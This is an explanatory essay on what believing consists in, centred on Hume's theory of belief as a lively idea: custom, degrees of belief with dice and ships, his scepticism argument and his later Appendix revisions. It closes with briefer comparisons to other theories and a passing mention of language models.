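# What believing consists in: Hume's lively ideas, later theories of belief, and the case of AI systems

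## What is being asked when we ask what believing is?

Philosophers use the word "belief" for the attitude a person has toward whatever they take to be true. Beliefs in this sense include creeds and firm convictions, but many are mundane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. The philosophers' word also doesn't carry the doubt that "I believe so" often expresses in conversation. Nearly every explanation of why somebody did something involves beliefs, yet it is hard to say what belief is. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the nature of the idea or belief*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), called it "one of the greatest mysteries of philosophy" and complained that nobody had even noticed the difficulty. H. H. Price, an Oxford philosopher who lectured on belief around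 1960, thought Hume exaggerated a little. Plato had already discussed belief, as Price pointed out in the Gifford Lectures' *Hume's Analysis of Belief*, but Plato and his successors were mainly interested in how belief falls short of knowledge. The question of what believing itself consists in was largely new.

Suppose Ruth and Sam are driving to the coast, and a man at a petrol station tells them that the bridge ahead is closed. They both understand him, picture the barrier across the road, and work out that the detour would take an hour. But Sam suspects the man is playing a joke on them, so although they both have the thought that the bridge is closed, only Ruth believes it.

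Ruth and Sam must be thinking of the same thing in order to disagree. If Sam had a different bridge in mind, or took "closed" to mean closed to lorries, he could doubt what he was thinking of without disagreeing with Ruth. Philosophers call the thing that Ruth believes and Sam doesn't a proposition, and they generally take propositions to be what sentences express. "The bridge is closed" and "Le pont est fermé" are different sentences that express the same proposition. That proposition is the content of Ruth's belief, Sam's doubt, the ferryman's hope (he will get more passengers) and the fear of the hotel owner on the far bank. Believing, doubting, hoping and fearing are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. Reports of them all contain a person, a verb for the attitude, and a clause beginning with "that".

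Separating content from attitude narrows the question to how believing a proposition differs from merely having it in mind.

Joining ideas into a statement does not distinguish believing from merely thinking, because a question can join the same ideas. "Is the bridge closed?" connects the bridge and the closure just as "The bridge is closed" does. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American philosopher and psychologist William James therefore counted four elements in any proposition that someone believes, questions or disbelieves. The subject, the predicate and the relation between them make up the object of the belief. The fourth element is the mind's attitude toward the whole, and only that attitude is the belief.

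The other quick answer, that Ruth has an extra thought that the thing is *really so*, fails because "The bridge really is closed" is just another proposition, which Sam can consider without believing it. Hume made a similar point about existence. He held that thinking of a thing and thinking of it as existing involve the same idea, so nobody comes to believe something by adding an idea of existence.

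The question also needs a time attached to it. Two hours later, Ruth is eating lunch and talking about her sister's wedding. Surely she still believes that the bridge is closed, though she isn't thinking about bridges. Her belief was occurrent at the petrol station, when she was thinking about the closure, and over lunch it is a standing belief (some writers say "dispositional"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an analogy. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, but "Corina is running a six-minute mile" cannot. The first sentence is about what she would do in the right conditions, and it would be false if there were no conditions in which she did it.

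The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that standing beliefs vary in how easily they come to mind. People also seem to believe things they have never thought about. Someone who believes that there are eight planets will agree at once that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, and it seems natural to say that they believed all of this before being asked. Philosophers often call such beliefs tacit, and whether they are beliefs in the full sense depends partly on one's theory of belief.

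"Believing" might name something that happens or something that a person has, and Price built his Gifford Lectures around the choice. Their *Introduction* contrasts an "Occurrence Analysis", on which believing is a mental event that a person could notice by looking inward, with a "Dispositional Analysis", on which it is more like being interested in cricket. Acquiring or losing such an interest is an event, but the interest itself lasts for years and shows itself now and then. On the dispositional analysis, it makes no sense to say of a man at 4.35 p.m. that he is now believing that it is going to rain, though it makes sense to say that he is now looking anxiously at the clouds.

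### Where the answers look for the difference

The older answers start from the moment at the petrol station when both people are considering the same proposition. They explain the difference between Ruth and Sam by something present in Ruth's mind and missing from Sam's. These answers come in two forms.

On one view, believing is an attitude different in kind from merely thinking of something. Franz Brentano, whom James quotes at length, compared believing to desiring. Nobody desires a thing without thinking of it, but desiring it is an entirely new way of relating to it, and no amount of thinking about the thing amounts to desiring it. Brentano held that judging something true likewise requires thinking of it and adds a new relation to it. John Stuart Mill also took the difference to be basic and could not analyse it further. James partly agreed with Mill. He thought that when we ask how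 belief feels from within, about all we can answer is that it feels like itself.

The rival answer is that Ruth is doing the same sort of thing as Sam, but her thought has more of some quality, such as strength, steadiness or intensity. In Hume's version, which is the best known, a believed idea is a livelier one. On this view, a person moves from doubt to belief when their thought gains enough of that quality, without any further act.

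Someone who says that belief differs in kind has to tell us something about the new ingredient, or make a good case that nothing can be said about it. Someone who says that belief differs in amount has to name the quality that varies and show that more of it always goes with belief and less of it with the lack of belief.

Many later philosophers looked for belief outside the present thought. One group turned to dispositions. To say that Ruth believes the bridge is closed is to say what she would be likely to do, say and feel in various circumstances. For example, she would contradict anyone who called it open, use its closure as a premise in planning the day, and feel surprised to see cars coming across. Price found a rather simple form of this approach in the Victorian philosopher Alexander Bain. Another group identified belief by its functional role, the pattern of causes and effects a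 state takes part in. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sorts the relevant conditions into input conditions (what typically causes a belief, such as evidence), output conditions (what actions it typically leads to) and conditions on how it interacts with other mental states. Other writers start from confidence and describe a person's opinions with credences, which are numbers from 0 to 1. These approaches overlap, and many philosophers have held more than one.

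The choice of theory also affects who or what can have beliefs. Some philosophers have denied that infants and nonhuman animals have them, because they think belief requires language. In much of the older literature, thermostats and chess computers had beliefs only on a permissive dispositional theory or in a derivative sense. The question is harder to dismiss for language models, AI systems trained to continue text, because they might count as believers on a wider range of theories.

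### Six tests

An account of belief ought to explain Ruth's belief at the petrol station and what happens to it when she falls asleep or changes her mind. An account that seems right about the first case can fail on the other two.

1. *How a person can either believe a content or merely entertain it.* To entertain a proposition is to have it in mind without taking a side. Hume imagined a companion who tells him that Caesar died in his bed and that mercury is heavier than gold: he understands every word, forms all the ideas his companion forms, and assents to none of it. The same thing happens within one person over time. When Sam reaches the barrier he comes to believe exactly what he doubted an hour before, so an account must find something that changed in him while the content stayed put.

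2. *How disbelief differs from having no opinion.* Sam thinks the bridge is open, and his cousin in Lisbon has never heard of it. Neither believes that it is closed, but only Sam disbelieves it. Philosophers usually treat disbelieving a proposition as believing its negation, and James concluded that the true opposite of belief is doubt and inquiry, since a man who disbelieves one thing has already made up his mind about another. That leaves the middle ground, which is more crowded than it looks. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, asks us to compare two readers who consider whether her mother sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. The first sees that he has no evidence either way and suspends judgment. The second has barely started thinking when the plumber arrives, and he drops the question. Neither has a belief on the matter, and only the first is agnostic about it.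 Friedman argues from such cases that suspending judgment is an attitude in its own right, against philosophers who equate it with believing neither side. McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, gives a blunter reason for thinking that the neutral position is more than an absence of attitudes: rocks do not believe or disbelieve anything either.

3. *How people keep their beliefs while asleep.* If believing that Rome was founded in 753 BC were only an event in the mind, Price observed in another of the Gifford Lectures, a person would stop believing it on turning to other things, and "every time we fall asleep we should lose most of the beliefs" of the day. Nobody accepts that result. Defenders of the occurrence view have a reply ready: a sleeper believes the date in the sense that, if he were to consider it, the event of believing would take place in him. Both sides can therefore allow for standing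 belief, and what divides them is whether the event or the disposition comes first in the explanation.

4. *Why confidence comes in degrees.* In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman called Jessie has a belief about Stalin (he started out as a Tsarist agent planted among the Bolsheviks), another about her son, who she thinks is in school, and a third about the tomato she is eating, namely that it is one. She regards the claim about Stalin as speculation, takes her son's whereabouts for granted while knowing that she could be wrong, and is nearly certain of the tomato. Most philosophers who treat assent as a mental act have allowed that it admits of degrees, but the nineteenth-century theologian John Henry Newman denied it, as Price notes in the Gifford Lectures' *Traditional Occurrence Analysis (II)*. Anyone who sides with Newman still has to say what it is that varies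 across Jessie's three opinions.

5. *How belief is connected with action.* Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and she wants one. That example, from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, shows belief and desire working as a pair, and the pairing matters. Ruth turns the car round because she wants to reach the coast by another road; had she wanted to photograph a closed bridge, the same belief would have sent her straight on. Sometimes the connection fails even when belief and desire are both in place. Price, in the Gifford Lectures, describes a man who believes that the 4.45 from Paddington will leave punctually and sincerely wishes to catch it. He has plenty of time, and money for a taxi, and he arrives five minutes late. No one doubts that all men are mortal, Price adds, and many die without having made a will. So the link has to be close enough for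 belief to explain what Sydney does and loose enough to let this man miss his train.

6. *Why we cannot believe at will.* Offer Sam a thousand pounds, before he has seen the barrier, to believe that the bridge is closed. He can say that it is. He can act as if it were, or drive ahead and look, but it seems that he can't simply believe it for the money. Picturing is different. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), Boespflug and Jackson point out that most of us can bring a pine tree to mind "just like that", and they report that most contemporary authors deny us any such direct control over belief. Indirect control is a different matter, and hardly anyone disputes it: a person can open a book at page 3 and so come to believe something about the first word there. The argument is over how deep the inability goes. The English philosopher Bernard Williams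 held that it is unlike our inability to blush by willing it, which is only a fact about how we happen to be built. According to the summary of his view in *Descartes and the Voluntariness of Belief* (2002), he thought that it follows from the concept of belief, because beliefs aim at truth. A minority rejects the premise. Descartes treated assent as an act of the will, and some philosophers now hold that we can believe voluntarily when the evidence is ambiguous. They too need to explain why Sam, who has every reason to want the thousand pounds, can't collect it honestly at the petrol station.

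## How did Hume explain belief and its degrees?

Hume's account of belief depends on a distinction he drew on the first page of the *Treatise*, in *Of the Origin of our Ideas*. He called everything present to the mind a perception and divided perceptions into impressions and ideas. Impressions are sensations, passions and emotions as they first appear, such as the taste of an apple or a burst of anger. Ideas are the fainter copies of impressions that people use in thinking. Hume thought the two differ only in their degree of "force", "liveliness" or "vivacity", terms he used more or less interchangeably. For example, he thought the red someone pictures in the dark is the same as the red they see in sunshine, but less vivid.

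Strict copying holds only for the simplest perceptions, such as the taste of a pineapple, which nobody can form an idea of without having tasted one. But people can combine simple ideas in ways they have never met. Hume, for example, could imagine a New Jerusalem with golden pavements and ruby walls. If the imagination can assemble almost anything, we can't tell whether a person believes an idea just from the fact that they have it in mind.

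It is less clear what vivacity is. Hume thought that everyone knows the difference between feeling and thinking, though he admitted that in fever or madness ideas may come close to impressions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, scholars still disagree about whether a perception's vivacity is how it feels or how it behaves in the mind. Hume's examples give some support to both readings, because he describes both how a lively idea feels and what effects it has.

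### The argument for the lively idea

Hume asked his question only about matters of fact, and mainly about things a person isn't perceiving at the moment, like the bridge down the road. He thought mathematics was different because someone who follows a proof can't conceive the opposite of its conclusion, so there is no puzzle about why they accept it. But anyone can conceive of the bridge as either open or closed, so we need to explain why they believe one rather than the other. Price, in the Gifford Lectures, slightly amends the point about mathematics, since mathematicians have hunches about propositions they haven't yet proved.

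In the section on the nature of belief, Hume argued roughly as follows.

1. To believe that something is so, a person must have an idea of it. The idea isn't enough, because people conceive many things that they don't believe.
2. Believing doesn't add an idea of existence, since there is no separate idea of existence to add.
3. It doesn't add any other idea either. Hume has all the same ideas as the companion who claims that Caesar died in his bed.
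4. So the difference must lie in the manner in which a person conceives the idea.
5. Only the force and vivacity of an idea can vary without making it an idea of something else. In the same way, a shade of colour can become brighter and remain that shade, but any other change produces a different one.
6. So belief gives an idea additional force and vivacity.
7. When we infer something we don't perceive, we start from something present to the senses or memory, and custom carries us from there to the thing inferred.

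Putting the last two steps together, he defined a belief as "a lively idea related to or associated with a present impression".

Someone might object at step 4 that Sam just swaps one idea for another, picturing the bridge closed while the man is talking and then picturing it open. Hume considered this sort of answer and thought it true but incomplete. Ruth can picture the bridge open too. Since they both conceive both sides and each believes only one, something has to distinguish the side each believes from the side each only conceives.

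Price points out that Hume used the word "incredulity" both for disbelieving a proposition and for merely entertaining it, because his argument required only that neither is belief. On Hume's theory, the natural way to distinguish them is to say that someone who disbelieves that Caesar died in bed has a lively idea of something incompatible, such as his being stabbed, while someone with no opinion has a lively idea of neither.

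Step 5 is the weak one. The comparison with colour is questionable, since a change in brightness may itself be a change of colour, an objection by other scholars that Jacovides (2024) notes in *Hume's Second Thoughts About Belief*. It's also hard to see why only vivacity can vary. Two people can think of the same closed bridge, one with dread and the other with amusement. Hume could reply that dread is a separate impression that accompanies the idea, but then he would need to explain why belief isn't a separate impression too. Without step 5, the argument establishes only that belief is some manner of conceiving, and Hume withdrew the step in the *Appendix* of 1740.

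He also appealed to experience. Suppose two people read the same book, one as a romance and the other as a true history. They understand the words the same way and receive the same ideas in the same order. Yet Hume claimed that the reader who believes the book has a livelier conception of everything in it. He enters into the characters' concerns, thinks about their friendships and enmities, and even forms some notion of their faces. The other reader has a fainter conception of it all and gets little pleasure from the book, apart from its style and ingenuity.

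The example is good evidence that belief isn't a matter of content, because the readers can understand every sentence alike and still disagree about whether the book is true. It is weaker evidence for liveliness. By the end, the believing reader has ideas that the other may lack, such as ideas of what the characters look like, so the two may no longer have exactly the same ideas. Hume would presumably say that the extra ideas are effects of the liveliness. His claim that people generally respond more faintly to a romance is also an empirical one, and plenty of novel-readers would disagree with it.

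Hume also thought liveliness explained why beliefs move people to act. A pain we feel now moves us to act at once, while a danger we merely imagine does not. Believed ideas fall in between, he thought, because belief makes an idea nearly as forceful as an impression and so gives it a similar influence on the passions. On this account, the idea of a barrier ten miles off can make Ruth turn the car round because she believes it.

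Hume concluded in a footnote to his definition that if belief is only a livelier way of having an idea, the mind doesn't need a special act of judging. Logicians of his time distinguished three acts of the understanding. In their view, we conceive when we simply survey ideas, we judge when we unite or separate them, and we reason when we do so by means of other ideas that show how the first ones are related.

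Hume thought he had counterexamples to the last two definitions. "God is" expresses a judgment, but if existence is not a separate idea, the judgment contains only one idea and unites nothing. A person who infers a cause immediately from its effect is reasoning, and in the strongest way, with two ideas and no third to connect them. He concluded that all three acts are just ways of conceiving things, and that the only remarkable difference among them arises when we are convinced of what we conceive. His argument works well against anyone who defines judgment as joining ideas, but less well against Brentano's view that judging is a new relation to something already in mind, since a person could stand in that relation to one idea as easily as to two.

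### How an impression enlivens an idea

The definition mentions a present impression because that impression supplies the liveliness. In *Of the causes of belief*, Hume proposed as a general rule that an impression leads us to related ideas and also gives them a share of its vivacity. He argued that a striking object makes us alert, and that while we are alert we do everything with more vigour. An unrelated object would end this alertness. But when the mind moves to something closely related, the change is so easy that we hardly notice it, and we conceive the new idea with the energy we already had.

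Hume put more trust in examples than in this mechanism, and his first example was a portrait. When we look at a picture of an absent friend, our idea of him becomes livelier, and so does any joy or sorrow the idea brings. A picture that looks nothing like him doesn't have this effect. If the portrait is out of sight too, thinking of him through it weakens the idea if anything, and we would rather think of him directly. So the effect requires both a relation between the two things and an impression of one of them. Nearness has a similar effect. When Hume was a few miles from home, everything connected with it affected him more than when he was two hundred leagues away.

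Looking at a friend's portrait can make our existing idea of him livelier, but it isn't how we come to believe that he exists. Hume varied the conditions one at a time to find out what produces belief. An impression from which he could at first conclude nothing became a ground for belief once he had experienced its usual consequences, so the impression alone wasn't enough. The belief then followed immediately, without any further act of reason or imagination that he could detect. He called this effect of past repetition "custom". When he replaced the impression with an idea, the mind still made the customary transition, but he found that no belief resulted.

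For example, someone who sees a flame thinks of heat and believes that it is there, while someone who only imagines a flame thinks of heat without expecting to feel any. Price compares an idea enlivened by an impression to the ghosts in the *Odyssey*, which revive when they drink blood.

People rarely notice the effect of custom on their thinking. A traveller who comes to a river stops at the bank without first recalling cases of drowning and drawing a conclusion from them. The idea of water brings the idea of sinking, and that brings the idea of suffocating, before he has time to reflect. This is why Hume said that probable reasoning is only "a species of sensation". When he preferred one set of arguments to another, he thought he was going by his feeling that it influenced him more.

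Hume argued that custom explains belief even when people learn what causes what from a single careful experiment. One instance can't form a habit, but he held that millions of earlier cases have accustomed us to expect similar objects in similar circumstances to have similar effects, and that this broader habit makes our belief about the new case firm.

### Why causes persuade us and resemblances usually don't

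The portrait example raises a problem for the theory Hume meant it to support. If resemblance and contiguity (Hume's word for nearness in space or time) enliven ideas, and a belief is just an enlivened idea, then both should produce beliefs. But when Price sees a cloud shaped like a dragon, he doesn't believe that there are dragons. He once drove through Doncaster while a circus was passing, and when he drives through again the streets remind him of the elephants, but he doesn't expect to see any.

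Hume raised this objection himself in *Of the effects of other relations and other habits*. He answered that we form two systems of things we call real. The first contains whatever we perceive or remember, and the second contains whatever custom connects with the first. He could neither see nor remember Rome, yet he believed that it had a certain government, religion and history, because custom connected his idea of the city with his memories of the conversation and books of travellers and historians.

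A mere resemblance leaves the imagination free. A poet may look at a meadow and think of the Elysian fields, but nothing obliges him to, and tomorrow the same meadow may suggest something else. Hume thought that we feel this looseness immediately and also learn from experience not to rely on such thoughts. With causes we have no choice, because a given impression always leads us to the same idea. This answer is plausible, but it shifts the theory's emphasis by explaining the dragon through how loosely the idea is fixed, which suggests that steadiness matters to belief at least as much as brightness.

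On this account, Ruth's belief about the bridge is an ordinary case of causal reasoning. Her present impression is the sound of the man's voice. Hume held that we trust testimony because we have learned from experience of human nature how people's words relate to the facts, though he added that we usually trust it more than experience warrants. In Ruth's experience, when people at petrol stations say that a road is closed, it generally is. Sam has the same impression, but something about the man reminds him of people who were joking, so his experience gives him reason both to believe the man and to doubt him.

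Hume then tried to turn the objection into evidence for his theory. Resemblance and contiguity can't do much alone, but they should strengthen beliefs that have another source, and he thought they do. Pilgrims who have seen Mecca or the Holy Land are more zealous believers afterwards. They have no new argument, but their lively ideas of the places enliven their ideas of the events that are supposed to have happened there. A lack of resemblance should likewise weaken belief. Hume used this to explain why people who profess to believe in eternal life take so little care about it. The life to come is so unlike this one that they form only a faint idea of it, and he concluded that most of them don't really believe in it.

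One of Hume's examples is hard to reconcile with his theory. A man on a high promontory conceives the ocean's extent more vividly from what he sees than from the sound of the waves, because what he sees resembles the ocean more than the sound does. But Hume says the inference is equally certain in both cases. If belief and vivacity are the same thing, it is odd that vivacity can increase while the man's certainty stays the same.

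Hume also tested his account against the effects of repetition. People find it almost impossible to give up opinions they have heard since infancy, and he guessed that more than half of all human opinions come from this kind of education. Similarly, after a master dies, his servants say they can scarcely believe it and still imagine him in his chair. Liars repeat their lies until they remember them as facts. Hume argued that if belief naturally belonged only to reasoning and the comparison of ideas, repetition alone could mislead our reasoning but never replace it. Since repetition does produce belief, he took this as support for the view that the vividness of an idea and the belief are "individually the same".

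However, opinions from education don't fit Hume's definition well, because they may have no present impression behind them. Price suggests that the full definition describes only sane or reasonable belief, which rests on experienced regularities, and that Hume regarded beliefs from other sources as silly, superstitious or pathological. This charitable reading gives Hume a way to criticise the pilgrim. It also implies that a lively idea is enough to make a state a belief, while the present impression is part of what justifies it.

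Although repetition can produce belief, Hume's account in *Of the probability of causes* implies that Sam couldn't earn his thousand pounds by repeating "the bridge is closed" to himself. Hume says that a person who deliberately repeats an idea is no more inclined to believe it than if he had considered it once. He explains that the acts of imagination are separate and, since no common object produces them, don't combine their force. Education, in his view, produces belief only through a very long repetition that nobody undertakes for that purpose. This agrees with the common view that we can't believe at will, though Hume says rather little about why the purpose should make such a difference.

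### Dice, ships and the strength of a belief

Force and liveliness come in degrees, but Price notices that the section containing Hume's official definition of belief doesn't mention degrees of belief. Hume took them up a few sections later, in *Of the probability of chances*, where he distinguished knowledge, which comes from comparing ideas, from proofs and probabilities, which come from experience. A proof leaves no doubt. Only experience tells us that the sun will rise tomorrow, for example, but it would be ridiculous to say that it will *probably* rise. Probability is evidence that leaves some uncertainty, and a person who relies on it believes with more or less hesitation.

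Hume imagined a die with one figure, say a circle, on four of its sides and another, say a cross, on the other two. Anyone about to throw it will expect the circle, with some doubt. Hume wanted to know how the greater number of chances produces this expectation in the mind. Saying that the circle is more probable does not explain it, because "more probable" here only means that more of the equal chances favour the circle.

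According to Hume, custom carries the mind with full force from the throw of the die to the idea of its landing with some side up, because dice always land. Nothing favours any particular side, so the force divides equally among the six. Four sides are marked with a circle and two with a cross, so four parts of the force unite on the idea of the circle and two on that of the cross. Since the die can't show both figures, the two combined impulses oppose each other, and "the inferior destroys the superior, as far as its strength goes".

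The example of the twenty ships works the same way, except that the chances come from experience. Suppose that of every twenty ships that go to sea, nineteen return. If twenty ships are now leaving port, Hume can easily picture nineteen coming home and one sinking. Judging a single ship is harder, because he now has nineteen images of that ship returning and one of it sinking. Since we reach one conclusion rather than many similar ones, the nineteen images must merge into one stronger image, as repeated strokes of a pencil make the colours brighter without adding to the figure. The contrary image weakens it, and the mind keeps only the force "which remains after substracting the inferior".

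So Hume does subtract the weaker side from the stronger. He wrote no formula, but a modern reconstruction can supply one. Let the undivided force be 1, and suppose that *a* chances favour one outcome and *b* favour the other, with *a* at least as large as *b*. Each chance receives 1/(*a*+*b*) of the force. The stronger side gets *a*/(*a*+*b*), the weaker side gets *b*/(*a*+*b*), and the difference between them is

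(*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*).

The probability *p* of the stronger side is *a*/(*a*+*b*), and the probability of the other side is 1 − *p*. The force that remains is therefore *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1.

| Case | Chances for and against | Probability | Force that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Hume's die | 4 and 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A single ship | 19 and 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
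| Almost even | 10,001 and 10,000 | 0.500025 | 0.00005 |

On this reconstruction, the strength of a belief isn't the same as the probability. Someone who thinks the circle has a probability of 2/3 has a belief of strength 1/3, whereas a modern theorist of credence would say 2/3. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has equal impulses toward heads and tails, which leaves a strength of zero and so no belief in either. This matches how people talk, since we wouldn't ordinarily say that she believes it will land heads. But someone who has never heard of the coin also has no force on either side. To tell these two people apart, Hume would have to consider the images each has weighed, if any, as well as the force that remains.

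The formula's result also doesn't depend on the amount of evidence. It gives 1/3 for two safe voyages out of three and for two thousand out of three thousand. Hume's division of a fixed force into equal parts supports that result. Elsewhere in the section, though, he says that the image is lively in proportion to the number of experiments behind it as well as to their superiority over the contrary ones, which suggests that the larger sample should produce a stronger belief. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, describes the intensity of a belief about chances as a function of how far the ideas of one outcome outnumber those of the others, but does not specify the function.

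Hume himself worried about cases where the chances are almost even. If one side has ten thousand chances and the other has ten thousand and one, we prefer the second, but nobody can run through that many images or feel so small a difference in vivacity. He compared this with money. We can feel that three guineas excite a stronger passion than two, but not that a thousand excite a stronger one than nine hundred and ninety-nine. We choose the thousand because we have learned a general rule from small sums and extend it to large ones. The rule is a sensible addition, but it lets a person judge one outcome more likely than another without feeling any difference between the two ideas, which is a difficulty for a theory that explains degrees of belief by vivacity.

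Hume allowed that mixed experience sometimes just weakens a habit, so that we expect the usual outcome less firmly but still immediately, without weighing the contrary cases. He thought this was uncommon, and that we usually know about those cases and compare them with the others. A third kind of uncertainty comes from analogy. Someone who has sailed only on small boats may expect a large one to behave similarly, but the less it resembles them, the weaker the expectation.

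Hume returned to the die in *Of Probability*, a section of his later *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, but left out the subtraction. He says that the mind meets the likelier figure more often as it considers the possible outcomes, and that these repeated views produce the feeling of belief by "an inexplicable contrivance of nature". He adds that if a die had a thousand sides marked alike and only one different, our expectation would be much steadier. Almost any theory of degrees of belief implies this, so the formula above reconstructs only the account in the *Treatise*.

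### Why doubt doesn't extinguish belief

Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason* that if doubts subtract from belief, enough of them should eliminate it. He then used the fact that this doesn't happen as evidence about what belief is.

Hume began with arithmetic. Its rules are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them, so merchants arrange long accounts in a way that makes errors show. A mathematician becomes surer of a new proof each time she goes over it, and surer still when her friends approve. Even in mathematics, then, our confidence depends partly on how reliable we have found ourselves to be.

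The same holds for ordinary judgments, and Hume thought this starts a regress. Suppose Ruth thinks the bridge is very likely closed. She should remember that she has sometimes misjudged such things, and lower her confidence a little. But her estimate of her own reliability is also a judgment that could be wrong, so she should lower her confidence again, and so on without end. Hume argued that although each correction may be small, nothing finite can survive an infinite series of reductions, so in the end reason should leave her with no belief at all.

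Critics have been harsh about the argument. The philosopher David Stove called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius", a remark that *Scepticism with regard to Reason* describes as extreme but not untypical. One mistake is mathematical, since endless reductions need not bring confidence down to nothing. If every round of doubt removed 1 per cent of the remaining confidence, about 37 per cent would be left after a hundred rounds and less than 1 per cent after five hundred. But if the first round removed a tenth of what was there, the second a hundredth, the third a thousandth and so on, about 89 per cent would survive however long the series continued. It is also unclear why a further doubt must always lower confidence. If Ruth learns that she is habitually too cautious, she should become more confident that the bridge is closed.

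Hume didn't accept the sceptical conclusion either, and he doubted that anyone ever had for long. Nature makes us judge, he wrote, just as it makes us breathe and feel. He used the argument to show what belief is. If belief were merely an act of thought, the argument ought to destroy it. But a person can go through it, find no error, and still believe as before. Hume inferred that belief is a feeling or a special manner of conceiving, which mere reflection can't destroy, and that it belongs more to the sensitive part of our nature than to the thinking part.

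Hume saw that this argument was incomplete. On his own theory, doubts are also lively ideas, and they should weaken a feeling as surely as they weaken a thought. He answered that the feeling survives because only the first correction or two come naturally. After that the mind is straining, its ideas are faint, and they no longer strengthen or weaken the belief much. An argument that would convince us in history or politics has little influence in metaphysics, even when we understand it perfectly, because the effort of following it disturbs the feelings that belief depends on.

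This explains well why people keep their beliefs, but a philosopher who thinks that believing is an act of judgment could use most of it too. She could say that people get tired and stop making the corrections after a couple of rounds, and that corrections they don't make don't weaken their beliefs. A better example for Hume is the person who follows the argument, can't find a fault in it, and still isn't convinced. Understanding how a conclusion follows seems to be different from coming to believe it, even if the sceptical argument is a bad one. The example doesn't settle whether that difference is a feeling.

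## Can an idea be vivid without being believed?

Hume found a counterexample to his own theory within about two years of publishing it. In a paragraph he wrote in 1740 for insertion in his section on the influence of belief, he conceded that a poem can affect the imagination more than a history does, and can seem to show us its object "in more lively colours". If belief were only liveliness, we ought to believe the poem over the history. Jacovides illustrates the point with a reader of *Dracula*, who may imagine the Count biting Lucy very vividly and believe none of it. The same reader believes that Dover is the capital of Delaware but pictures almost nothing when thinking of it.

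The 1739 version of that paragraph ranked poetry and belief on one scale. Good poetry came below belief, and a poet at the height of his enthusiasm came close to it and had "a counterfeit belief". The new version uses two scales. A poem may have the brighter images, but when custom carries us from a present impression to an idea, the mind's response has "something more forcible and real" in it, even if the imagination seems less stirred. Hume added that we easily tell the two responses apart because the passions also feel different. For example, a passion that would be disagreeable in real life can be highly entertaining in a tragedy.

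The counterexample contradicts the premise that two ideas of the same object can differ only in force and vivacity. At the end of the Appendix, Hume withdrew the premise and said it would have been nearer the truth to write that such ideas "can only be different by their different feeling". He called this error "of less importance" than his trouble with personal identity, and in the same paragraph he admitted another mistake, about how we judge distances. Some scholars conclude that he was only correcting his wording. Jacovides disagrees, and he seems to be right, because the premise had left vivacity as the only possible difference between believing an idea and merely conceiving it.

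Another insertion gives an example that doesn't depend on brightness. Two men have shared an experience, and one has forgotten it. His friend describes the scene, and the forgetful man understands every detail without recalling any of it. Then some small circumstance brings everything back. Hume says that the man has the same ideas as before, that only their feeling has changed, and that he now assents to them. This example is better than that of the two readers because it compares one person's ideas a few minutes apart. But the man may well have believed his friend's story before he remembered anything. If so, he already had the belief, and the feeling that came with the memory was a feeling of remembering.

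### New arguments for a feeling

Hume had given up the old premise, so he needed new arguments. In the Appendix, he argues that belief must be either a new idea joined to the conception or "merely a peculiar feeling or sentiment". He rejects the first option for two reasons. He repeats that there is no separate idea of existence, and he adds that the mind can join and separate its ideas as it pleases. If believing were a matter of adding an idea, people could therefore believe whatever they liked, and they can't.

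The argument works well against its target. Sam can add ideas of reality, truth and certainty to his thought of the closed bridge and still not believe that the bridge is closed. But this doesn't show that belief is a feeling. It could instead be something like a habit, which nobody can acquire just by deciding to.

Hume therefore needs some reason for considering only two options. The original section relied on a similar assumption, that belief must differ from mere conception either in its content or in the manner of conceiving. Marušić (2011), in *Belief and Introspective Knowledge in Treatise 1.3.7*, traces this assumption to Hume's confidence that when we believe something, we know immediately that we do. She argues that he thought we could know only the intrinsic features of our perceptions in this way. This explains why he considered no other options, but it fits badly with his doubts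 about people who profess to believe in eternal life, since many of them would presumably be surprised to hear that they don't believe in it.

Hume often criticised the superstitious, but the involuntariness of belief also makes that criticism harder to justify. Qu points out in *Hume's Doxastic Involuntarism* that if we can't believe otherwise than we do, and nobody ought to do what they can't, then it is false that the superstitious ought to believe something else.

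The Appendix then considers a third possibility, that belief is a separate impression accompanying the idea. Hume thought desire works this way, as a further impression attached to the idea of some pleasure. He denied that belief does, and appealed to experience. When he hears an acquaintance's voice from the next room, he at once pictures the man there with the things around him. When he sees walking legs but the rest of the body is hidden, he imagines the head and shoulders. In each case the ideas take a firm hold on his mind, but he can find no extra impression beside them. He allowed one exception. When someone settles a question after long doubt, the relief they feel is separate from the conclusion.

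Jacovides objects that these examples count equally against Hume's own view that a certain feeling accompanies every belief. If we notice nothing special when we supply the missing head, why suppose there is a feeling at all? Hume answers that the feeling is a way of having the idea, so we shouldn't expect to find it as a separate item. But it is unclear what difference this makes to anyone's experience. Before the Ides of March, Cassius wanted Caesar dead, and afterwards he believed that Caesar was dead. On Hume's theory, the desire involved two perceptions and the belief only one, but Jacovides doubts that Cassius could have discovered this by looking inward.

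Hume's other arguments appeal to simplicity and explanation. He says we plainly have a firmer hold on what we take to be fact than on fiction, so we need not look for anything else. This will convince only people who already think that firmness and belief always go together. He also says that custom and a present impression are just what is needed to explain the firm conception, so nothing is left to produce a separate impression, and that the firm conception explains all of belief's effects. But if an impression can pass its liveliness to an idea, it could surely pass it to an impression attached to the idea instead. Hume's account of how experience leads us to expect things would work either way. The new arguments are therefore much stronger against the added idea than against the added impression.

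### Reid's objection about disbelief

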